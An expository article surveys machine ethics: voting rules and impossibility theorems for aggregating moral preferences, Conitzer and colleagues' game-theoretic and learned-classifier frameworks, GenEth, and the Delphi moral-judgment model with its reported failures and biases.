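# Machine ethics frameworks for autonomous decisions: moral models and voting on human moral preferences

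## Machine ethics and the basics of counting votes

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines take account of moral considerations in the choices they make without human control, whereas the older field of computer ethics deals with what people do with their computers. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) drew this contrast in an early statement of the field. Its main example was the driverless train, which was then spreading from airports to city metros. If such a train runs out of control towards a junction, with five track workers on one line and a child on the other, its software will determine which line it takes, whether or not the engineers considered that situation.

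Some proposals in machine ethics have the machine follow the judgments of ordinary people. A computer first models these judgments and then counts them like votes, using methods from voting theory.

Allen and colleagues set aside whether a machine could ever be a full moral agent, with intentions and free will, and worked on the narrower engineering problem of how to make it act like one. In *Automating Moral Reasoning*, written for students, Slavkovik (2022) distinguishes moral decisions from other decisions by whose preferences go into them. Someone who picks a restaurant by her own taste and budget is making an ordinary decision, but she is making a moral one if she likes meat better than tofu and still ranks the vegan dishes higher because animals suffer. Slavkovik adds that it is far from clear how to find out what others want or how much weight to give it. Voting is one answer to both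 questions.

Two cases recur in the work on this subject. In the first, a self-driving car has lost its brakes and must harm one group or another. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the car can stay on course and hit a wall, killing its three passengers, one of them a child, or turn aside and run over an athlete who is crossing on a red light with his dog. Each outcome is an alternative, and its features are measurable properties such as the number of people who die, their ages, and whether they were crossing legally.

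The other case is kidney exchange. Some patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney, but the patient's body would reject it. Two such patients can swap donors, and larger circles of swaps are also possible. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* that algorithms already determine which patients receive which kidneys. The natural features to consider include the chance that the patient's body rejects the organ and how urgently the patient needs it. Other features are open to dispute, and Conitzer and colleagues ask whether it should matter that one candidate has given a large sum to medical research.

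### Principles written in, or judgments learned

The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach sorted designs for machines that make ethical decisions into top-down and bottom-up. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) defines top-down design as choosing a comprehensive ethical theory and writing it into the machine, where it governs how the machine evaluates every course of action. The theory might be utilitarianism (do whatever produces the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone), the Golden Rule, or the three laws Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories. In bottom-up design, the engineers write in no theory, and the machine discovers its ethical standard through learning, trial and reward, or simulated evolution.

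Top-down design requires someone to choose a moral theory, and every candidate gives answers that seem wrong in some cases. A plain utilitarian program would approve taking a healthy patient's organs to save five others, which most people consider immoral, as Conitzer and colleagues note. An action's consequences never end, so a machine that had to add them all up would never finish. The principles philosophers offer also sometimes recommend incompatible actions or none at all. In their book *Moral Machines* (2008), Wallach and Allen concluded that top-down theories are unworkable for real-time decisions.

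That verdict may be too harsh. A review of the book, *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, cites a counterexample. Two computer scientists, Pereira and Saptawijaya, took judgments about runaway trolleys that people across many populations share and found that they fit the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect. They then wrote a program that applies the doctrine. The program is narrow, but it runs and supplies reasons that a person can follow. Slavkovik sees a related advantage in building machines to obey a stated theory, which is that their builders can test whether they do.

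Bottom-up design lacks that advantage, because the builders have no independent standard for judging the machine's choices. It also depends on reliable examples of right and wrong. Few such examples exist until someone pays to create them, and Slavkovik asks who gets to supply them. A machine can also learn from bad examples. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from the people it talked to, learned to post offensive messages, and the company took it down.

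The distinction is not strict, and hybrids are common. The voting proposals are hybrids of a sort. Their moral content comes from the bottom up, from people's answers, but the designers decide which features to describe and how to count the answers. The counting method can determine the outcome.

### Three ways to count the same ballots

Suppose nine people have each ranked three possible ways of allocating a kidney, *a*, *b* and *c*.

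| Number of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 3 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 2 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

A collection of rankings like this is a preference profile. If it doesn't matter who holds which ranking, the profile only needs to give the share of voters who hold each one. Here, four ninths of the voters hold the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, three ninths hold *b*, *c*, *a*, and two ninths hold *c*, *b*, *a*. A voting rule takes a preference profile and returns one or more winners.

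Plurality, the rule most people know from elections, counts only first places. Here *a* has four, *b* has three and *c* has two, so *a* wins, although five of the nine voters rank it last.

The Borda count, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda, uses the whole ballot. An alternative earns one point for each alternative that a ballot places below it. With *m* alternatives, then, the one in position *j* earns *m* − *j* points, which for three alternatives means 2, 1 and 0. The totals are:

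- *a*: 4 × 2 = 8
- *b*: (4 × 1) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 12
- *c*: (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7

So *b* wins.

Copeland's rule compares every pair of alternatives. An alternative beats another if more voters rank it above the other than below, and its score is the number of alternatives it beats minus the number that beat it. Here *b* beats *a* by five votes to four and beats *c* by seven to two, while *c* beats *a* by five to four. Copeland's rule therefore picks *b*, with two wins and no losses, and puts *a* last, with two losses.

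The voters' preferences are the same in each count, yet the allocation that wins under plurality loses every head-to-head contest. Whoever chose the voting rule therefore determined which allocation was selected.

Even voting rules that are better than plurality can disagree with each other. The opening example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate A has the most first places, eight, and wins under plurality. B has the highest Borda score, 44 against 38 for C. But C beats each of the other three head to head, including B by 11 votes to 10, so Copeland's rule selects C. Borda and his contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet argued over whether the margins of victory should count or only the victories, and voting theorists are still divided.

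With only two alternatives, all three rules give the same result, because each picks the one the majority prefers. This is the case for a car that can only stay on course or swerve. The rules can give different results when the car has a third option, or in a kidney exchange with hundreds of possible swaps.

### What no voting rule can do

Could a cleverer rule escape these troubles? The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a famous answer in 1951. He asked for a procedure that turns individual rankings into one collective ranking, and he laid down conditions for it, which appear here in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them:

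- The procedure accepts any combination of rankings that the voters might hold.
- It always produces a proper ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every voter prefers one alternative to another, so does the collective ranking.
- There is no dictator, that is, no voter whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others think.
- The collective ranking of any two alternatives depends only on how the voters rank those two (the "independence of irrelevant alternatives").

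Arrow proved that no procedure meets all of these conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters greater than one.

The last condition is the least obvious, and plurality fails it in the nine-voter example. Suppose the two voters who rank *c* first change their ranking to *b*, *c*, *a*. All nine voters still order *a* and *b* as they did before, but *b* now leads *a* by five votes to four, where before it trailed by three to four. The order of *a* and *b* has changed only because two voters changed their opinion of *c*. The Borda count also fails the condition. If, starting from the original ballots, the four supporters of *a* move *c* up to second place and the three supporters of *b* move it down to last, every voter still ranks *a* and *b* in the same order, but *a* now wins with 11 points to 8 for *b*.

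Pairwise majority voting does satisfy independence, but Condorcet found in 1785 that it can produce cyclic collective preferences. If three people rank three alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*, then majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, so no alternative is best. Copeland's rule does give a result on these ballots, but it is a three-way tie, which would not help a car with no brakes choose among the alternatives.

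Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method of combining rankings, so a designer cannot claim that a machine simply does "what people prefer" when there are three or more options and people disagree. The theorem does not show that every set of rankings causes trouble, or that all rules are equally bad. Some political theorists, following William Riker, have concluded from it that the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that nobody can reasonably insist on all the conditions at once, and Arrow himself called them value judgments. The theorem also does not apply if voters supply more than rankings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists grades as one way out. Arrow left out the strength of preferences on purpose, because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. A computer model can attach a number to how much each voter likes each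 alternative, but somebody still has to decide that a 3 for one voter means as much as a 3 for another.

When a machine makes a choice, it needs only a winner, not a full ranking, and it needs voters who tell the truth. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that accept all possible rankings, always return exactly one winner, and allow at least three alternatives to win. Every such rule either is a dictatorship or has some profile in which a voter gets a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this strategic voting, as opposed to sincere voting.

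In the nine-voter example, plurality elects *a*, the outcome that the two voters who rank *c* first like least. If both pretend that *b* is their favourite, *b* wins by five to four. If only one does so, *a* and *b* tie. Under the Borda count, the four supporters of *a* might try to help *a* by ranking *b* last, but then *a* stays at 8, *b* falls from 12 to 8, and *c*, which they like least, wins with 11. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that a voter can gain from a false ballot in some elections, but not that this is possible in every election or that voters will know enough to do it. Their result does not apply to majority voting between two alternatives. It also leaves room for rules that use chance, such as drawing one ballot at random and following it, under which nobody gains by lying. Such a rule may still be unsuitable for allocating kidneys in a hospital.

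### From ballots to models of voters

In an ordinary election, people vote on the options in front of them, but a car with failed brakes has no time to hold a vote and may face a situation that nobody has considered before. Besides discussing a framework drawn from game theory, Conitzer and colleagues suggested getting around this problem by using machine learning to infer how much different people or groups value different moral factors. Designers could then give the machine the values of one person or group, only the values that everyone shares, or some combination. One way to combine them would be to use a model of each person's values to predict their vote on the options. Conitzer and colleagues thought a combination might be morally better than any single human, because other people's values would outweigh one person's idiosyncratic mistakes. Voting may correct those mistakes, but it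 would not correct the ones that most people make.

Conitzer and colleagues raised this possibility in half a sentence of a short position paper, and Noothigattu and colleagues later built such a system. They observed that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles that an engineer could write down, and proposed aggregating people's opinions on dilemmas instead. Their system collects people's choices between pairs of alternatives, learns a model of each voter, merges the models into one, and applies a voting rule to the preferences it predicts. They implemented it for self-driving cars, using answers from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine website.

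## Representing a moral dilemma as a game

Conitzer and colleagues suggested voting as part of a search for a general method by which machines could make moral decisions. They observed that artificial intelligence has gained a great deal from methods that carry over from one application to another. A better algorithm for planning under uncertainty, for example, is useful to everyone whose problem involves such planning. Moral decisions had no comparable theory, and without one, engineers would have to write separate rules for each application, such as cars or kidney exchanges.

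A general method would have to be more exact than most moral philosophy. Conitzer and colleagues wanted a theory, presumably a quantitative one, that specifies which particular actions are right or wrong across a wide range of situations. It would need a standard way of describing those situations, and because software in 2017 could not work reliably from ordinary language, they looked for a more abstract one. One of their two frameworks trains a program on human judgments about listed features, and the other describes the dilemma as a game.

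In game theory, a game is any situation in which several parties with different interests affect one another through their actions. Game theorists often draw a game as a tree. Each branching point is a decision by one player, each branch is an action, and each endpoint, or leaf, lists the payoffs, meaning what each player ends up with. These trees look promising for ethics because selfishness, loyalty and fairness all concern how one person's actions leave another better or worse off.

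### The trust game

Player 1 receives $100. She may give any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples that amount and passes it to player 2. He may then return any part of it to player 1. Suppose she gives $50, so he receives $150. If he returns $75, she finishes with $125 and he finishes with $75. If she gives nothing, she finishes with $100 and he finishes with nothing.

Conitzer and colleagues draw a smaller version, in which player 1 gives multiples of $50 and player 2 returns multiples of $100. It has seven leaves:

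| Player 1 gives | Player 2 receives | Player 2 returns | Player 1 ends with | Player 2 ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| $50 | $150 | $0 | $50 | $150 |
| $50 | $150 | $100 | $150 | $50 |
| $100 | $300 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| $100 | $300 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| $100 | $300 | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| $100 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts with the last decision and works towards the first. We assume that each player wants only to get as much money as possible, and that player 1 knows this about player 2.

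1. If player 1 has given $50, player 2 can finish with $150 or $50. He returns nothing.
2. If she has given $100, he can finish with $300, $200, $100 or nothing. Again he returns nothing.
3. Player 1 foresees both choices. She will finish with $100 if she gives nothing, $50 if she gives $50, and nothing if she gives everything. So she gives nothing.

The same argument works for any amounts, since player 2 loses a dollar for every dollar he returns. The players therefore end up with $100 and $0, although both would prefer the outcome in which player 1 gives $50 and player 2 returns $100.

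People don't play this way. When Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the game in 1995, their subjects generally gave money in both roles. A taste for gambling does not seem to explain this, since many people who trust in the game are averse to taking the same risk in an equivalent lottery, according to *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020). People also treat a risk that depends on another person differently from other risks. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* describes how the economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser developed the idea of "betrayal aversion", a reluctance to trust because one might be betrayed.

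Conitzer and colleagues think the game-theoretic analysis of the trust game leaves out ethics. Many people feel that it is wrong for player 2 to keep everything after player 1 has given him money, and as player 1 they expect him not to. When people depart from what game theory prescribes, researchers often point out that nobody can do a full analysis in their head, but Conitzer and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason here, because the trust game is so simple.

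### Why altruism is not enough

The obvious repair is to change the payoffs so that each player cares about the other. Game theory allows this, since a player's utility (the quantity he tries to maximise) can include someone else's welfare. *The Morality Game* (2026) presents an online platform for cooperation research, with artificial players that work this way. In one example, player 1 has trusted player 2, who can now either take 5 and leave her 1, or take 4 and leave her 9. This player 2 hates her. He gives her payoff a weight of −0.8, against 1 for his own, so he almost certainly takes the 5. If the weight were above one eighth, he would prefer to repay her trust, because he would be giving up 1 to bring her 8. *Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI* (2017) proposes a similar addition, a "Kantian value" that researchers would take from trust-game experiments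 and add to the players' monetary payoffs.

Conitzer and colleagues accept that adjusted payoffs can capture altruism, but they argue that betrayal is different because its wrongness depends partly on what happened earlier. Suppose a woman knowingly puts a man in a position where he can either benefit them both or benefit himself even more while hurting her badly. Taking the second option seems wrong partly because of what she did for him. Whether an act is ungrateful, disloyal or a broken promise also depends on the past.

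A fixed weight on the other player's money cannot reproduce this. If the experimenter had instead handed out the money by lot, $50 to player 1 and $150 to player 2, and then let player 2 send $100 to player 1, he would have the same options as in the trust game after she gives $50. An altruist with a fixed weight would therefore make the same choice in both cases. Yet many people would say he owes her something only in the trust game, where he has the money because she took a risk.

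Conitzer and colleagues conclude that whether a player ought to care about the other must be determined as part of solving the game, so the players' concern for each other can't be written into the payoffs at the leaves of the game tree beforehand.

This may be too strong. Only one path leads to each leaf of a tree, so a modeller could in principle lower the payoff of every leaf that follows a betrayal. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018) does something similar by pairing the trust game with a second game of "conscience", in which player 2 scores higher the more he returns and lower the more player 1 gave him. Player 1 may then reasonably send any amount, depending on what she believes about player 2. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, instead let the weight that one player puts on the other's payoff vary with how the other behaves, so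 that players repay kindness with kindness and meanness with meanness. Both approaches need somebody to define conscience or kindness. If a designer had to do that separately for each game, the rules would again be ad hoc, and this is the better argument for a method that finds the betrayals by itself.

### Solving the game again

A solution concept is a general rule for working out how a game will, or should, go. The usual one is backward induction with selfish players. *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games* (Letchford, Conitzer and Jain, 2008) proposes an alternative. As Conitzer and colleagues summarise it, the program solves the game, modifies the players' preferences based on the solution, and then repeats both steps. After the modification, player 2 wants player 1 to receive at least what she could have received in the previous solution,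 unless this would leave player 2 with less than he would have received in that solution.

In a talk, Conitzer and colleagues illustrated the idea with a "parking game". Player 1 can wait, which gives her 3 and player 2 nothing, or move aside. If she moves aside, player 2 can pass, which gives her 4 and him 1, or steal her parking spot, which gives her nothing and him 3.

Backward induction begins with player 2, who prefers 3 to 1 and steals the spot. Player 1 foresees this and waits, since 3 is better than 0. This first solution sets the benchmarks at 3 for her and 0 for him. Stealing would leave her with 0, below her benchmark. Passing would give her 4 and him 1, so both would reach their benchmarks, and his modified preferences favour passing. When the program solves the game again, player 1 compares 4 with 3 and moves aside, and both players do better than in the first solution. A player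 2 with fixed altruism would also pass if he gave her payoff more than half the weight of his own, but he would give way just as readily to a driver who had done nothing for him.

The small trust game takes longer to settle. The first solution gives benchmarks of $100 for player 1 and $0 for player 2. If player 1 gives $50, player 2 must now return $100, because returning nothing would leave her with only $50. If she gives $100, he returns $100 and keeps $200. Giving $50 is now best for her, and the resulting $150 for her and $50 for him become the new benchmarks. If she gives $100 in the next round, a return of $100 would leave her below her new benchmark, so he returns $200. She therefore gives everything and finishes with $200, while he finishes with $100. Another round changes nothing, because she could never finish with more than $150 by giving $50.

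The rule has a different result with finer steps. If player 2 can return any amount, the first modification makes him return exactly what player 1 gave. She then finishes with $100 whatever she gives, so backward induction does not determine her choice, although that choice could be worth as much as $200 to him. In *On “Indifference” and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, Megiddo (2023) argues that small perturbations cannot deal with such ties, since the choice may matter a great deal to the other players, and that those players' utilities can be used to break them. If player 1 breaks the tie in player 2's favour, she gives everything, and he finishes with $200 to her $100, the reverse of the split in the small version. So the rule, at least in the form that Conitzer and colleagues summarise, prevents betrayal but does not determine how the players should share the gains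 from trust.

The modified preferences are a prediction about how a decent human player behaves, but they would be part of a machine's design. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people who build AI systems have to specify the systems' goals and, to some extent, how they form beliefs. A car with these preferences would still gain nothing from them in the parking game unless the other driver expected it to pass.

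### What the tree leaves out

A runaway train is about to kill an innocent person, player 2, who is standing on the track. Player 1 can do nothing or switch the train to another track, where it will kill another innocent person, player 3. In Conitzer and colleagues' talk, the payoffs for players 1, 2 and 3 are 0, −100 and 0 if player 1 does nothing, and 0, 0 and −100 if she switches the train.

Many philosophers, and many other people, think that switching the train would be wrong because it kills someone, while leaving it alone only lets someone die. The game tree doesn't represent this difference. It has one decision with two branches, each of which lowers one bystander's payoff by 100. A drawing may label the branches "do nothing" and "move train", but the labels are not formally part of the game. Swapping players 2 and 3 swaps the branches, so any solution concept that depends only on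 payoffs and structure must treat the two actions alike.

Conitzer and colleagues propose labeling one action at each decision point as passive, which here means leaving the train alone. This small addition breaks the symmetry but doesn't determine how much passivity should count. If there were five people on the first track, the label would be the same, and the designer would still have to decide whether saving five justifies killing one. The label can also be hard to assign. Software that steers a car has to issue commands to keep it in its lane as well as to swerve, so calling one of them passive is already a moral judgment.

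The game tree also omits people's roles. If a doctor can save either her own patient or somebody else's, the tree is symmetric, though most people would think that she has a special duty to her own. The tree also omits the wording of a dilemma, and whether this is a fault depends on the machine's purpose. People often judge the same dilemma differently when it is worded differently. Conitzer and colleagues note that a machine meant to predict human judgments would have to reproduce this inconsistency, whereas one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid it.

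A game tree can leave out facts that affect what people deserve. If player 2 deserves repayment or blame for something he did earlier in the game, a solution concept like the one from 2008 might already account for it. A previous criminal conviction lies outside the game, so the tree needs extra information to represent it. The designer could instead add the crime to the beginning of the tree, but then someone must decide how far back in a person's life the game should start.

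Letchford and colleagues defined the 2008 concept only for two players with perfect information, meaning that each player can see the full state of the game, as in chess but not poker. The runaway train involves three people, so the passive label alone would not make the concept apply to it. A kidney exchange involves many more. With three players, the benchmarks of two of them may conflict, and the rule would need a way to choose between those benchmarks. With imperfect information, player 2 might receive no money and be unable to tell whether player 1 gave nothing or her gift was lost, so he could not know whether he owed her anything.

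### Later moral solution concepts

Later researchers have studied moral behaviour in larger games, but mostly from different starting points. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) examines Kantian equilibria, in which each player picks the action that would be best if everyone picked it. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate might get 2 each and two who defect 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Selfish players both defect, since each gets more by defecting whatever the other does. Kantian players cooperate, because each gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect.

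This idea extends to any number of players. In one of Istrate's examples, twenty people can each send in their name for a prize, but a sender wins only if nobody else sends a name. If everyone sends a name, or no one does, nobody wins. The Kantian answer is for each person to send their name with a probability of one in twenty.

Istrate proves that finding the best common strategy when players may randomise is NP-hard even for two-player symmetric games, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. When several actions are equally good for everyone, players who choose different ones can end up with the worst outcome. The theory fits best where all players have the same actions and the same position, and Istrate suspects that no practically useful version covers games in general. The trust game fits poorly because only one player can give first and only the other can repay. A Kantian player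 also ignores what the others have done when evaluating an action, which removes the dependence on the past that made betrayal wrong. Istrate offers some easier other-regarding concepts, and a scale of greed that runs from Kantian to purely selfish players, but these don't restore that dependence.

Naumov and Yew (2019), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, present a logic for stating when an agent or a group faces a dilemma, rather than for choosing what to do about it. They cover both coalitions and imperfect information. Basu (2020), in *The Samaritan's Curse*, considers what would happen to a group if its selfish members became moral. The subtitle, *Moral Individuals and Immoral Groups*, suggests that improving each player's preferences separately may not be enough to extend a two-player concept to larger groups.

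None of these proposals extends the method of Letchford and colleagues to games with more players or hidden information. Duke University's *Publications of Vincent Conitzer* includes no title between 2009 and 2024 that indicates such an extension, but its list of articles also omits the 2017 paper, so this is weak evidence that none exists. Several later titles concern human judgments about medical decisions, including a 2020 article on adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to human values.

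## Learning right and wrong from labelled examples

The second framework of Conitzer and colleagues uses machine learning instead of a game tree. Researchers describe a set of dilemmas by their morally relevant features, ask people which actions are right and which are wrong, and give a program the descriptions and answers. The program searches for a pattern that connects the two. The result is a classifier, which sorts new cases into categories, here "right" and "wrong".

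Suppose the cases are crashes in which a car could swerve. The researchers record how many lives swerving would save on balance, and whether the people in the car's new path were crossing illegally. The program might learn a points system that reproduces most of the answers. Swerving gets 2 points for each life saved on balance, loses 2 for each life lost on balance, and gets 1 more if the people in the new path were crossing illegally. It counts as right if the total is above zero. In a new case, swerving would kill one person who is crossing illegally and save two who are crossing legally. The total is 2 + 1 = 3, so the answer is "right". The classifier would also label it right to swerve away from one lawful pedestrian and hit one unlawful one, with a total of 0 + 1 = 1, even if nobody who supplied labels had thought about such a case.

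A classifier's output can differ from some of the labels it learned from, because a simple rule that fits most of them will usually miss a few. Conitzer and colleagues see this as an advantage, and it is part of their reply to the worry that a machine taught by people can never be morally better than they are. They also think the program might discover general principles that nobody had noticed. But the procedure has no way to distinguish a careless label from one given by the only person who noticed something the others missed, and the classifier may override both.

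### Choosing features and labels

Within one domain, the features are fairly easy to list. For a crash, they include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. But a classifier built on these works only for crashes, and Conitzer and colleagues wanted features that apply in every domain. They looked to moral psychology, where Haidt and Joseph had proposed five "moral foundations": harm and care, fairness and reciprocity, loyalty, authority, and purity. They also considered the philosopher Bernard Gert's long list of morally relevant features.

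The drawback of general features is that someone has to identify them in each case. A car's sensors can count pedestrians but can't measure loyalty. Anyone who records that a doctor's act was disloyal has already made much of the moral judgment, leaving the classifier to learn only how much disloyalty matters. Conitzer and colleagues suggest combining their two frameworks to address this. A program could first solve a dilemma as a game, using a moral solution concept like the one from 2008, and then pass the verdict to the classifier as another feature. This would give the classifier some information about betrayal without a person having to identify it.

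The simplest way to label an action is as wrong or not wrong, but a program could instead estimate how wrong it is, or how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose one action is 90 percent likely to be a minor wrong, and another is 10 percent likely to be a wrong a hundred times worse. If the minor wrong counts as 1, the expected wrongness is 0.9 for the first action and 10 for the second. A yes-or-no classifier that picks the likelier answer would forbid the first and permit the second. An action that 70 percent of people call wrong is not necessarily 70 percent likely to be wrong.

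In most of the voting proposals, people choose the better of two alternatives instead of labelling each one right or wrong. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) explains what such comparisons miss. A utilitarian and a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, would probably agree that killing four people is worse than killing one. The deontologist would add that both are wrong, while the utilitarian might accept killing the one. They give the same answer to the comparison, so no program could learn this difference from it.

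Conitzer and colleagues also want people to be able to understand the classifier, since ethics often requires someone to act rightly and to explain why the act was right. The points system for crashes is easy to understand, because anyone can see that the lives saved decided the case. People can't read off the reason for a decision in this way from a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

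### When the wording changes the answer

Framing effects are changes in people's answers caused by the wording of a question or the order of several questions. A list of features omits the wording, as a game tree does. This makes framing effects harder to reproduce in a machine meant to predict people's answers and harder to avoid in one meant to make coherent judgments.

Suppose a hundred people read that an action will save 200 out of 600 lives, and seventy of them approve. Another hundred read that 400 out of the 600 will die, and thirty approve. Both descriptions have the same features, so the program receives 100 approvals and 100 disapprovals for what looks like one case. It will estimate that half of people approve, which is wrong for both groups. The researchers could improve the prediction by adding the wording as a feature. If they want coherence instead, they must decide which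 wording, if either, brought out people's considered view, and they can't determine that by averaging the two results.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted in virtual reality than when they read a text. Labels from an online questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to what the same people would do or want in a real crash.

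### GenEth and explicit principles

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson went further in requiring reasons for moral verdicts. Their program GenEth (2014) produces a written principle, not just a classifier that returns verdicts. It uses whole numbers to score how far each action satisfies or violates certain duties, and compares two actions by the differences between their scores. Ethicists supply cases on which they agree, and the program searches for a logical rule that gives the agreed answer in all of them.

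An earlier program by the Andersons learned such a rule from a handful of cases. In each case, a patient has refused treatment, and a health worker can either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker has duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. The program inferred that the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. A doctor can read this rule, dispute it, or look for a case where it fails.

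The training cases have to be uncontroversial so that their labels don't conflict. But several principles may fit the same few cases and imply different judgments about the next one. The ethicists' agreement on the training cases is then no reason to prefer the principle the program found over the others.

### Delphi

In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a program called Delphi online that worked from ordinary language instead of a list of features. A user typed a short description, and Delphi returned a short moral verdict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that Delphi classified "killing a bear" as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

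Delphi is a language model with 11 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues made it by further training UNICORN, a model for answering common-sense questions, on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments. Most of these come from an older dataset, Social Chemistry, for which crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 everyday situations. The situations came from sources such as an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Jiang and colleagues then created more entries by rewording existing ones. For example, they turned statements into questions, and changed "kind" to "rude" in "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". The collection therefore holds far fewer than 1.7 million independent opinions.

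The researchers tested Delphi on entries they had kept out of its training. The table shows the percentage of entries labelled correctly by Delphi, by the general language model GPT-3 when given thirty examples, and by a program that always gives the most common label.

| Task | Delphi | GPT-3 | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, up to the individual, or bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| Bad or not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
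| Agree or disagree with a moral statement | 98.0 | 82.2 | 50.0 |

Their overall figure for Delphi is 92.8 percent, the average of two tests in which crowdworkers rated its written verdicts. A verdict passed if most of its three raters found it plausible. In the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report 79.5 percent for GPT-4, which had received no examples. Some of the gap between Delphi and GPT-4 may come from GPT-4's unfamiliarity with the labels, since GPT-3, a much weaker model, reached 82.8 percent with thirty examples.

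These scores indicate that Delphi could predict everyday judgments by people like its crowdworkers, who were mostly educated, white and American. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle dilemmas, because one source of the Norm Bank deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing. The case of a car that must kill somebody is closer to those subjects than to everyday questions such as whether to run a blender at 5 am.

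Delphi's failures were often strange. It rated practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Torturing a cat in secret was cruel, but doing so "if others don't see it" was okay. Genocide was wrong, but okay if it created jobs. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* lists verdicts on Christmas presents for one's own children, where spending $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. A program that takes in ordinary language can in principle reproduce human framing effects, but people are unlikely to judge drumming differently at 12:15 and 12:30. Soon after people began sharing such answers, a disclaimer appeared on the website, followed by terms that visitors had to accept before using it.

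Delphi also made more errors about some social groups than others. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every statement Delphi disagreed with as bias. Delphi disagreed in 1.3 percent of cases overall, but in about 6 percent of those naming a group by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent, so Delphi may have partly treated the original wording as a claim about how the world is.

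### Adding rules to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find the patterns in morality by collecting many people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls later held that ethical theory must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can correct common opinion as well as the other way round. The 2025 version includes a hybrid system that tries this. For the description "mass genocide for greater good", it works as follows:

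1. A language model rewrites the description in several ways, and a parser splits it into parts such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. Delphi labels each version and each part as positive, neutral or negative.
3. Written rules based on ten principles of Gert's, such as "do not kill", add their own labels.
4. The system finds the labels that contradict one another and searches for the judgment that best resolves the conflicts.

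Delphi alone had labelled the full description neutral. It labelled "achieve a greater good" positive, but it labelled "mass genocide" and the rule against killing negative, and the hybrid's final verdict was negative. The hybrid did 3.7 percent better than Delphi on morally charged questions that users had devised to make Delphi fail, and 2 percent worse on the Norm Bank. It also lets a person trace which labels produced a verdict.

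One reason Jiang and colleagues give for learning from examples is that it leaves less room for the researchers' own values. The hybrid loses some of that advantage, because somebody had to choose Gert's principles over other philosophers', but the tradeoff seems worthwhile because the hybrid does not approve of genocide.

### Does a prediction become a norm?

Talat and colleagues object to the whole enterprise. They argue that even a perfect version of Delphi could only match a poll of the people who labelled its examples, taken when they labelled them. Such a poll might usefully describe those people's views, but "it's wrong" is a verdict on how someone ought to act. Talat and colleagues hold that a program which outputs such verdicts creates and reinforces norms, even if its makers intend only to describe people's views.

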